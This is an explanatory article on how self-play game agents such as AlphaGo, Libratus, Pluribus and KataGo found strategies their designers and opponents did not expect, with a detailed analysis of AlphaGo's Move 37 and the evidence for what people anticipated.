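# Unanticipated strategies of superhuman game-playing agents against human opponents

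## How game-playing agents learn, and what their designers specify

Game-playing agents are computer programs that choose actions in a game to reach a goal, usually winning. Computer scientists have built them since the 1950s and have long measured their progress in matches against strong human players. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and its programmers had supplied much of its chess knowledge by hand. Most agents that have beaten leading players since about 2015 instead learned how to play, largely from games against themselves. Several won with moves, bets or manoeuvres that neither their designers nor their opponents expected. People have also beaten some of these agents with strategies that the agents could not handle. Both outcomes result from how the agents are trained and how little of their strategy their designers specify.

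### The agents and their games

Eight agents supply most of the well-documented cases:

- AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, plays Go and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games.
- KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu first described in 2019.
- Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker.
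- Pluribus, by the same two researchers, plays the six-player form of that game.
- Ataraxos plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces from the other.
- Diplodocus, from Meta, plays Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conquest, in the version without messages.
- Cicero, also from Meta, plays Diplomacy with messages and negotiates with people in written English.
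- AlphaStar, from DeepMind, plays the real-time war game StarCraft II.

Go, Stratego, two-player poker and one-on-one StarCraft II are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. Six-player poker and Diplomacy have more than two players, which greatly affects what theoretical guarantees are possible.

The games also differ in what the players can see. Go is a game of perfect information, since both players always know the exact state of the board. Poker, Stratego and StarCraft II hide part of the state. In Diplomacy the board is open, but the players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The amount of hidden information varies widely. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Ataraxos, reports that a Texas hold'em player may hold any of 1,326 hands, while Stratego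 allows more than 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements of the pieces.

Playing well with hidden information requires a different kind of reasoning. The value of a move in Go depends on the position it leads to, but in poker, as Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in their paper on Libratus, the value of an action depends on how often a player takes it. For example, a bluff makes money only if the opponent cannot be sure it is a bluff.

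### Policy, value estimate, search and self-play

A simple game can show how the parts of a learning agent fit together. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each position. Before training, the agent might take one counter half the time and two counters half the time. The agent's *value estimate* is its prediction of its chance of winning from a position, which is no better than a guess before training.

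In *self-play* the agent improves by playing against copies of itself. Suppose it plays a few thousand games with the random policy and records who won. A player facing one counter always wins, a player facing two wins half the time, and a player facing three wins a quarter of the time. So from four counters, taking one and leaving three wins 75% of games, while taking two wins 50%, and training shifts the policy towards taking one. Training also teaches the policy to take both counters whenever two remain, and because its opponents are copies, they do the same. Against these opponents, three counters become a certain loss and four a certain win. After a few rounds the policy has learned, without anyone programming the rule, to always leave its opponent three counters.

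*Search* means looking ahead through continuations before choosing a move. A half-trained agent with four counters in front of it can simulate each of its two moves, compare its value estimates for the resulting positions, and pick the better move. The toy game is small enough to search to the end, but Go is not, with about 250 legal moves per turn and games of about 150 moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo uses its policy to narrow the search to promising moves and its value estimate to stop searching long before the end of the game. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of continuations the program simulates before it moves.

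AlphaGo Zero joined these parts into a loop, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out in full. One neural network produces both the policy and the value estimate. For each move of a self-play game the program ran 1,600 simulations, and the search usually favoured stronger moves than the bare policy did. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

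$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p$$

together with a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing. Here $z$ is the result of the game (+1 or −1), $v$ the result that the network predicted, $\pi$ the move probabilities after search and $p$ the network's own. The first part pulls the value estimate towards what actually happened, and the second pulls the policy towards what search recommended. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle starts again. In three days the program played 4.9 million games this way. David Silver, who led the work, describes self-play in an interview that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, reprint as a process that piles up "micro discoveries" by the million.

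Search is harder when part of the state is hidden, because the program has to look ahead from a position it can't fully observe. Ataraxos uses a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It draws many plausible arrangements, plays out each candidate move under them, and averages the results.

### What the designers write down

The designers of a game-playing agent specify the rules of the game, the permitted actions, a reward and a training method. Sometimes they also supply human games for it to imitate. The reward is usually simple. AlphaGo's training gave +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for the moves in between, so a strange-looking win counted as much as a conventional one. The strategy comes out of training. Brown and Sandholm write in *Libratus* that the agent's strategy "was not programmed in, but rather generated algorithmically".

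Designers can still influence an agent's style, most directly by training it on human games. AlphaGo's policy first learned to imitate human play from 30 million positions on an online Go server, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. Self-play then moved it away from imitation, and the resulting policy won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on imitation. DeepMind made a cleaner comparison with AlphaGo Zero by training a network of the same design only to predict human expert moves. That network predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within its first 24 hours of training.

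An agent's play also depends on which actions it considers. The rules of six-player poker let a player bet any whole-dollar amount from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus considers only one to 14 bet sizes at each decision because considering every amount would require too much computation.

Designers can also reward intermediate progress. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) built an agent for an online war game played on a grid. Two of them had built an earlier agent for the same game. When that agent was rewarded only for winning, self-play settled on an over-aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit, and extra rewards fixed this. The 2026 agent had far more training and did well with only the win/loss reward. The same reward can therefore produce quite different strategies, depending on how long training runs.

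Designers can encourage unexpected moves without specifying which ones. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo, like DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero program, mixes random noise into its policy at the start of a search during training to help it discover "unexpected moves". The noise gets a quarter of the weight. Without trying a move, the policy cannot learn that it is good. Wu chose the amount of noise, and the results of the games determined which moves the policy kept.

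### Equilibrium and exploitability

How well a learned strategy performs depends on the opponent. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, an opponent who always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock would average zero against this player, and always playing scissors would average −0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the *best response*, the strategy that scores highest against a particular opponent. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more a best response scores against it than perfect play by both sides would give. Perfect play in this game averages zero, so this player's exploitability is 0.25.

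A player who mixes the three evenly has an exploitability of zero, because every reply to that mix has an average payoff of zero. When both players use it, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

Equilibrium play is safe in two-player zero-sum games. At an equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by switching strategy, and because the opponent's gains are the other player's losses, no switch can leave the equilibrium player worse off. The equilibrium player can still lose single games, but Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on Pluribus, state that it does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players alternate sides.

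In rock-paper-scissors, the even mix also wins nothing on average, even against someone who plays rock every time. An equilibrium player can win in more complex games because opponents make mistakes that lose against it. An agent could try to win more by modelling an opponent's habits, but it would then become exploitable itself. Constant paper wins 0.25 points a round against the player who favours rock, but loses a full point a round to constant scissors. For this reason, Libratus, to a first approximation, made no attempt to exploit its opponents, and Pluribus played a fixed strategy that did not adapt to theirs, and both beat people without needing a model of how they played.

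With three or more players, the second step of the argument fails. One player's change of strategy can now hurt a second player and benefit a third, without hurting the player who made it. Facebook AI says in its announcement of Pluribus that a player can lose in such games while playing an exact equilibrium. Coordination is also a problem, which Brown and Sandholm illustrate with the Lemonade Stand Game. Each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many, one for each rotation of the ring. Players who compute an equilibrium separately will probably compute different ones and end up badly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped equilibrium as the goal for six-player poker and aimed for a program that consistently beat strong human players.

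Even with two players, self-play does not automatically reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to beat its latest copy cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. Designers counter this in several ways. AlphaGo trained against opponents drawn from a pool of its earlier versions, AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents, and Ataraxos's training kept each update small enough to damp the cycling. The poker programs used regret minimisation, a form of self-play whose average strategy provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

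### What "superhuman" measures

Researchers call an agent superhuman when it is stronger than the best human players in ordinary play, and they usually show this with a match. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). Libratus beat four specialist professionals by 147 big blinds per thousand hands over 120,000 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). Pluribus won 48 big blinds per thousand hands over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. That result is solid, but its standard error of 25 makes it much less certain than Libratus's. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history.

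Ratings are the other common measure. An Elo rating summarizes a player's results as a single number, and on the scale DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Straka and his co-authors are unusually explicit about the basis for their label, citing first place in ten consecutive weekly standings, first place when they recomputed the ratings from 173,776 games, and winning records of 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest humans.

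Match results and Elo ratings are both incomplete measures of strength. DeepMind called AlphaGo Zero superhuman because it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. This is strong evidence, but it is based on the assumption that strength against one opponent carries over to others, which is not always true, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo relies on a similar assumption because it ranks all players on a single scale. Sokota and colleagues call it "useful but flawed" for Stratego, partly because randomness in good play can compress the margins between players.

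People also rarely have long to study the machine during a match. The Ataraxos team tried to allow for this by spreading 20 games over three weeks and telling Niemeijer in advance that the program would not adapt to him. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people had learned to beat the StarCraft II agent, and another for the team game Dota 2, as they gained experience against them. They suggest this may be because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

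Exploitability would settle the matter, but nobody can compute it for games of this size. Brown and Sandholm calculated it exactly for cut-down versions of poker, but the full two-player game has 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, too many to go through even once. Researchers can instead train an opponent against one fixed agent and see how much it wins, which shows that the agent's exploitability is at least that large. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents trained this way beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

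## What makes a strategy unanticipated

An unanticipated strategy is one that specific people did not expect, so identifying one requires knowing what they believed beforehand. They may be the agent's designers, its opponent or the community of expert players, and their expectations often differ. Match results and exploitability don't show whether a strategy was unanticipated, because they measure how well an agent plays.

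A strategy can be well known to experts and still be unanticipated by the opponent, as in the last game of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov. With the score level, Kasparov chose a dubious opening to steer the machine into positions it would handle less well. Chess players already knew the refutation, a knight sacrifice, but Kasparov reasoned that a program would not give up a knight without a concrete gain. Deep Blue made the sacrifice, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

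People may also fail to foresee a single move, a whole style of play, or a kind of action they thought impossible. Kasparov knew the knight sacrifice, but he mistakenly thought a machine would never make that kind of sacrifice.

### Expecting a win without expecting the moves

Designers usually expect their agent to play well without knowing which moves it will make. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can confidently predict the arrival. Yudkowsky likewise has little idea which moves Kasparov will choose in a chess game, but expects him to win because he knows Kasparov's goal and trusts his ability to reach it.

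A designer can be confident that an agent will win without being able to predict how. Suppose, for illustration, that the designer is 95% sure the agent will win and can guess each of its moves correctly half the time. The chance of guessing the first ten moves in a row is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand.

Designers can expect an agent to find new strategies without knowing which ones. Wu added noise to KataGo's search to help it find unexpected moves, which only makes sense if there were good moves that the network had not yet found. Reporting that a strategy surprised the designers is therefore not enough, because they may well have expected some strong new strategy and been wrong only about which one. A useful report describes the strategy specifically enough that somebody could have predicted it.

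### Novelty, strength and creativity

Novel play is common in complex games and often surprises nobody. Deep Blue could consult a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, and no position after move 19 of the second game in the 1997 match appeared in it. Only a few of the moves after that point astonished anyone.

"New" also has two meanings, which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as we know, nobody has had it before. In both cases, the idea must also be surprising and valuable. In Boden's example, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is psychologically creative, even though Shakespeare had it first.

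Learning agents also rediscover known strategies. Dharna and colleagues describe two cases from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting always scores higher in a single round. Agents that trained independently kept defecting. Researchers then tried LOLA, a method in which each agent takes into account how its actions change what the other agent learns. To their surprise, the LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, a strategy game theorists had studied for decades, which starts by cooperating and defects only after the other player has defected. A later method, M-FOS, found zero-determinant extortion, a strategy that secures one player a larger share of the gains from cooperation. Theorists had identified it only about ten years earlier, so the result would have been new if researchers had run M-FOS a decade sooner.

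Strength is separate from both novelty and surprise. In the game with four counters, always leaving the opponent three is perfect play, and anyone who has analysed the game expects it. A terrible move can surprise everyone. Such a move is not creative under Boden's definition, because it has no value, but it is still unanticipated.

Boden also distinguishes three kinds of surprise. An idea may be statistically unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar style of thinking in a way that nobody had noticed. Or it may seem impossible until someone has it, because the existing style of thinking ruled it out. In board games, the rules fix the legal moves from the start, so a program that finds a strange move is only exploring what the rules already allowed. The move can still surprise expert players in the third way, because their conventions are narrower than the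 rules.

### Weak emergence

Philosophers also call behaviour that nobody wrote into a system emergent. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the system's parts and from outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system. Its main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three are. These rules determine everything that happens, but the only known way to find out whether one pattern of five living cells will grow forever is to run the game.

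Strategies learned through self-play look weakly emergent, because the rules, the training method and the random starting network determine them, but designers discover them by running the training. But weak emergence is different from being unanticipated. Bedau insists that it does not depend on what anyone knows or suspects. If designers repeat a training run with the same random numbers, they get the same strategy, which is as emergent as before, but now they expect it. A tactic that programmers write by hand is not emergent, but it can still surprise an opponent.

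Showing that a learned strategy is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense is also hard. The rule of leaving three counters isn't weakly emergent, even if an agent learns it through self-play, because a short argument gives the same answer. A player facing three must leave one or two, and the other player then takes them all. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Go, but nobody has proved that none exists, as Bedau's definition requires. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a more basic objection from Wilson (2013), that an account based on what people cannot derive describes their knowledge rather than the world. Even if Wilson is right, weak emergence depends on what anyone could ever derive, so it differs from being unanticipated, which depends on what certain people expected at a certain time.

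Ronald and Sipper (2001) count a system's behaviour as emergent only if it surprises an observer who fully understands the system's design. They concede that people are easily surprised, so they also ask how much effort the observer needs to reconcile the behaviour with the design. By this standard, a designer's surprise is more informative than an opponent's, since the opponent may know very little about the program.

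### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Kasparov was in that position in 1997. He had beaten Deep Blue 4–2 the year before. The IBM team then prepared in secret, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch on a University of Alberta website.

Kasparov won the first game on 3 May. Deep Blue was already losing when it made a puzzling rook move on its 44th turn, and the game ended after Kasparov's reply. Fifteen years later, Murray Campbell, one of the machine's three designers, told the writer Nate Silver that the program had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random, according to an article by Klint Finley that Chess Daily News reprinted. Other accounts attribute the move to a fail-safe. If so, the designers had foreseen that the program might fail to choose a move, but not which move it would then play.

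Silver argues that the move badly shook Kasparov, who took it for a sign of superior intelligence. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston repeats the argument but cautions that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play.

Kasparov suspected cheating because of different moves, played the next day. On moves 36 and 37 of the second game, Deep Blue passed up chances to win pawns with its queen. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved a bishop to a square where it stifled Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov and many others thought this too sophisticated for a computer, and he alleged that a grandmaster had intervened. Deep Blue later moved its king to the wrong square. Analysts at the time concluded that this gave Kasparov a way to force a draw, but he missed it and resigned. The error is only weak evidence against his accusation, since a human helper could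 also have missed the draw.

Later retellings have merged the two games. Finley places a single mysterious move at the end of the first game or the start of the second, "depending on who's telling the story", and attributes it to the bug. He also quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising the move as "defending while ahead". That description fits the bishop move in the second game but cannot fit the rook move, which Deep Blue played when it was about to lose. Campbell's story about the bug does not explain the bishop move.

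Deep Blue's designers had planned some of what troubled Kasparov. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* describes a tactic that the team learned while training with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and then added to the code. A player can pile up pieces behind a closed file (a column of the board) and choose when to open it, instead of opening the file first and then moving a rook to it. The second game fits this description. By move 25 Deep Blue had both rooks lined up on the edge of the board behind its own pawn, and the pawn exchange on move 36, one of the moves that made Kasparov suspicious, opened the file. C. J. Tan, who worked on Deep Blue, says on IBM's *Deep Blue* page that Kasparov had prepared for a computer, but "we programmed it to play like a grandmaster".

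The moves, the results and Kasparov's accusation are well documented. In 2016 Kasparov said his respect for the Deep Blue team had grown after he researched the match for a book. Campbell's explanation is one person's recollection, though he was well placed to know. If he is right, Kasparov saw deep intelligence in a move with no plan behind it. Surprise alone is therefore not evidence of a plan. A random legal move will often surprise an expert more than a good one does, and only the program's calculations, or a pattern that recurs over many games, can distinguish the two.

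### Evidence of what people expected

The best evidence that a strategy was unanticipated dates from before it appeared. Designers can write down what they expect from training, and experts can guess an agent's next move before they see it. Live commentary is also useful because the commentators do not yet know how the game will end.

It is also easier to tell that a result was unanticipated when the expectation was specific. *AI Finds A Way* includes a story from the physicist Mario Krenn, whose program designed quantum optics experiments. Krenn had allowed it two sources of photon pairs, each able to produce three-dimensional entanglement, and assumed that the result could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later the program had found a state with ten, using a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know. Because he had expected a specific maximum, the result clearly proved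 him wrong, even though the technique was not new.

For games, researchers can also estimate how likely a human player would be to choose a move, using a network trained to imitate human games, like the one AlphaGo started from. One improbable move picked out afterwards is weak evidence that an agent plays differently from people, because human experts may play such moves too. Suppose that on each turn a human expert has a 2% chance of playing a move that the network rated below one in a thousand. Over 75 turns, the chance that the expert plays at least one such move is 1 − 0.98<sup>75</sup>, or about 78%. The evidence would be stronger if the agent played such moves much more often than human experts do. Even that would not show that the moves were unanticipated, because the designers may have expected the agent to play differently from people.

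Memories are weaker evidence because people retell the games that astonished them and forget the ones that went as expected. Other people's reactions can also change how surprising an event seems. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, recalls that he did not grasp how unexpected its Move 37 was until he saw the public's response.

### How *AI Finds A Way* collected its stories

*AI Finds A Way*, which Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, now contains much of the first-hand testimony about surprised designers. Its 26 accounts come from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen include newly collected testimony, and ten come from interviews, blog posts, papers and other public sources. The team sent a call for stories through its networks and social media, and wrote directly to researchers who seemed likely to have one. The call asked for cases in which AI "acted in a way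 that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe, and included a sample story to show the length, detail and degree of surprise wanted. The team selected and edited the submissions and promised contributors a chance to read the paper before final publication. It mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone.

The collection is valuable because research papers rarely record what their authors expected. It shows that designers in many branches of AI have been surprised, and often what surprised them. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace", but the collection cannot show how often it happens, because they asked only for surprising stories and did not count the projects in which nothing surprising happened. The call for stories also told contributors that the unexpected was routine.

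Only three of the 26 accounts concern agents that beat leading players at Go, poker or Diplomacy. David Silver recalled AlphaGo in an interview four years after the match, and Noam Brown recalled Libratus in one six years after. The Diplomacy account is new and comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero and also played against Diplodocus. The text around the quotations also needs checking. For example, it describes Libratus as a neural-network agent, but Libratus didn't use a neural network.

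## AlphaGo's moves outside human convention

AlphaGo's best-known move came on 10 March 2016 in Seoul, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he expected an easy victory. Google, DeepMind's parent company, wrote afterwards that the 4–1 result had surprised everyone, including its own team. AlphaGo had won the first game and was playing black in the second. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right edge, and some people watching thought it was a mistake.

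### The fifth-line shoulder hit

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Players number the lines from the edge. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, because the edge forms one of the walls, while stones further in have more effect on the centre. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) cites a saying that there is influence on the fourth line and territory on the third, but "on the second line there is only defeat".

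A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre. The opponent typically responds by extending along the edge, which gains territory but lets the player who made the shoulder hit build a wall of stones facing the centre. Against a stone on the third line, this is an ordinary trade, because each stone the opponent adds has two empty points between it and the edge. AlphaGo played its shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth, so each added stone would have three empty points behind it. Professionals considered that too much territory to give away. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says that players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

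A viewer recalls in *What was so great about Move 37*, a LessWrong discussion, that Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere. The viewer thinks Redmond believed somebody had entered the move wrongly. Silver also remembers Go players suspecting an operator error, and Quartz's *It's not a human move* reports that some people suspected a glitch.

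The move surprised AlphaGo's designers too. Marc Lanctot was watching in DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the game to the room. Baker was taken aback and briefly stopped talking. He then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen the move, and said he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. Lanctot recalls that the group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

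*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He eventually lost, and told reporters that he was "speechless" (*AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol*, American Go E-Journal, 2016). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said he was speechless too. He relied on Go experts to judge the moves, saying he was pleased that AlphaGo had played surprising and beautiful ones "according to the commentators".

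### How the search chose it

AlphaGo had a policy trained to imitate strong human players. After the match, Google reported that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human", an estimate Dean traces to this policy. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a later web page, shortens the claim to a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which wrongly suggests that AlphaGo itself had almost no chance of playing the move.

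AlphaGo used its imitation policy to suggest moves for its search, although it had also learned a stronger policy through self-play. Silver and colleagues found that the imitation policy worked better for this purpose, presumably because people consider a wide range of promising moves while the self-play policy concentrates on a single best one.

The search runs many simulations from the current position. In each simulation, at each position it reaches, it follows the move with the highest total of

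$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's value, averaged over the simulations that have tried it, and $P$ is its *prior*, the probability from the imitation policy. $N$ is the number of visits to all the moves in that position, $n$ is the number of visits to this move, and $c$ is a constant the designers set to 5. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It is larger for moves that people are likely to play, grows as the search continues, and shrinks each time the search tries the move.

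Suppose the search has made 100,000 visits without trying a move with a prior of 0.0001. That move's bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √100,000, or about 0.16. If the best rival move has a total of 0.56, the search will examine the unlikely move if its value is above 0.40. AlphaGo's values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the bonus offsets a chance of winning that is about eight percentage points lower.

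An untried move has no average value yet, so the program needs a starting value for it. The AlphaGo paper sets the running totals for a new move to zero. If the starting value is also zero, which represents an even game, the program won't try an unlikely move until the move's bonus alone exceeds the best rival move's total. This takes 40,000 visits if that total is 0.10, and about 1.25 million if it is 0.56. The program therefore discovers unlikely moves much more easily when the game is close.

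The bonus falls quickly once the search has tried the move. At 100,000 total visits, one earlier try would halve the bonus to 0.08, and nine would cut it to 0.016. A conventional move with a prior of 0.3 would still have a bonus of 0.16 after about 3,000 visits of its own. The bonus can get an unlikely move examined, but the search will keep returning to it only if the simulations give it a high value. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits when the search ends, so Move 37 must have had a high enough value to overtake moves with far larger priors.

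The high value AlphaGo gave move 37 came from two sources: the value network, which predicts the winner from a position, and a fast, simple policy that played the game out to the end from that position. The published version of AlphaGo weighted them equally. In the version that faced Lee, DeepMind had trained the value network on games that AlphaGo played against itself, and had repeated the process several times. The fast policy had learned from human games. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post, infers that the high value must have come from self-play through the value network. This is likely, but the fast policy may also have contributed, because it only had to play out what followed move 37, and even human-style play from there may have favoured Black.

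The same post raises the possibility that the search would never have tried the move. The rule allows this because AlphaGo had only two hours for the whole game. With unlimited time, the growing bonus for untried moves would eventually lead the search to try every legal move. A separately trained copy of AlphaGo might also have valued the move differently.

DeepMind's public descriptions of move 37 are incomplete. Google's post gives the 1 in 10,000 estimate but not the visit counts or the values of the rival moves, so readers cannot reconstruct the decision from it. The published program also rescaled the imitation policy's probabilities before using them, so the prior in the search may not have been exactly 0.0001. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that AlphaGo considered only the most promising paths and chose the best move among them. This describes most of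 its moves well, but the imitation policy had rated move 37 as extremely unpromising. The exploration bonus and the value estimate brought it back into consideration.

### Moves that looked slack

Some of AlphaGo's other moves seemed too timid. Go players call a move slack if it gives up points that a sharper move would have kept. AlphaGo's training did not reward it for keeping those points if it could win without them, because every win scored +1 and every loss −1, whatever the margin.

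Suppose the program is ahead and must choose between two moves. A safe move wins 98% of the time, usually by a point or two, and an ambitious move wins 90% of the time, usually by 20 points. AlphaGo's reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the safe move has an expected reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 and the ambitious one 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. A player trying to win by as much as possible would choose the ambitious move and see the safe one as a mistake. Strong human players also play safely when they are ahead, but they usually judge their safety by counting points, so they are reluctant to give points away. An observer who counts points may even conclude that the program is losing its advantage when its chance of winning is going up.

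When a program is behind, the same reward favors risky moves instead. Losing by 30 points counts the same as losing by half a point, so a long shot is worth trying even if it will probably increase the margin of defeat.

The match against Lee has no final scores to check this against, because all five games ended in resignation, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Close scores would be ambiguous anyway. Silver and colleagues describe a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself after 70 hours of training, which was decided by half a point, but games between equal players are often close.

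AlphaGo also made soft-looking moves when it had no lead to protect. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on the program's games against itself, Fan points to Black's block on move 13 of one game, which professionals would consider soft. Baker and Fan describe a stranger case, in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line for only four points of territory. Most players would have rejected these moves immediately, since they also strengthened White. But AlphaGo's stones kept two groups of White's stones apart, and over the following exchanges it wore down White's influence and reached a winning position.

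### AlphaGo Zero and the corner sequences

AlphaGo began by learning to imitate people, so much of its play was conventional. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 as playing familiar openings and standard defensive moves, some of which modern engines rate as inefficient.

Some of AlphaGo's preferences also had human precedents. DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, a commentary on the fifth game against Lee, describes one of the program's favourite *joseki* (established corner sequences). AlphaGo played White in that game, and the professional Chang Hao pointed out that Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century, had already thought this joseki clearly favoured White.

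By early 2017 AlphaGo was also departing from the textbook, for example in how it played the 3-3 invasion. In this move, a player places a stone where the two third lines cross, inside a corner that the opponent has started to claim. The invader takes the corner, but the textbook continuation gives the opponent a strong outside position, so players had long considered the invasion unsuitable for the opening. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook moves that secure the corner. Baker and Fan explain that this leaves the corner slightly less secure but gives the opponent much less influence outside it.

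AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from the rules and random moves. DeepMind recorded what it learned during a three-day training run. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups could survive. It also discovered joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals use. After 10 hours its most frequent corner sequence included a weak move, and after 47 hours its most frequent sequence was a 3-3 invasion that is also common in professional games. Later in training, AlphaGo Zero replaced this invasion with a variation previously unknown to people.

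AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board until the group runs out of room. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, which surprised the DeepMind team.

In the interview, Silver says that the program discovered all the joseki (corner sequences) that people play, then discarded some in favour of its own. The paper traces five human joseki and the five sequences that the program favoured at different stages. This supports the pattern he describes, but it doesn't show that the program found every human joseki.

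The rediscoveries are good evidence that those joseki are more than custom, because a program that started with only the rules arrived at them too. The sequences that AlphaGo Zero stopped using are not necessarily bad, especially in games between people. The paper measures how often the program played each sequence against itself, and even a small difference in value could make it switch. People are less able to exploit such a small advantage.

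A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so human games were unnecessary for reaching that level. But Master also used hand-designed inputs and fast playouts, which AlphaGo Zero did not, so the result doesn't show how much human conventions were holding Master back, or whether any particular corner sequence was better.

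### Whether move 37 decided the game

Hassabis calls move 37 "decisive" in his 2026 essay. He writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win, and calls this "incredible foresight".

People who followed the game disagreed about the effect of move 37. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post from 2016, describes how the stone affected the centre and the upper side. Lee felt he had to defend the upper side instead of extending along the edge, and near the end of the game AlphaGo pushed him back two lines there. But the post also cites expert commentary that Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37, and concludes that the move did not win the game "in analytical terms". In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) quotes the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, who blamed the defeat on Lee's mistakes in overtime. Lee himself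 said he had never felt he was leading.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a stronger program, would have inserted one other exchange of moves and then played where AlphaGo did. According to KataGo's main developer in the LessWrong discussion, a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25%, and its evaluation of the game hardly changes over the move and the two or three that follow. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about equally good.

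If a program's evaluation is already based on good play by both sides, a good move leaves it unchanged and only a bad move changes it, so an unchanged evaluation does not by itself count against the move. The better evidence against calling the move decisive is that AlphaGo had alternatives that would have given it about the same chance of winning.

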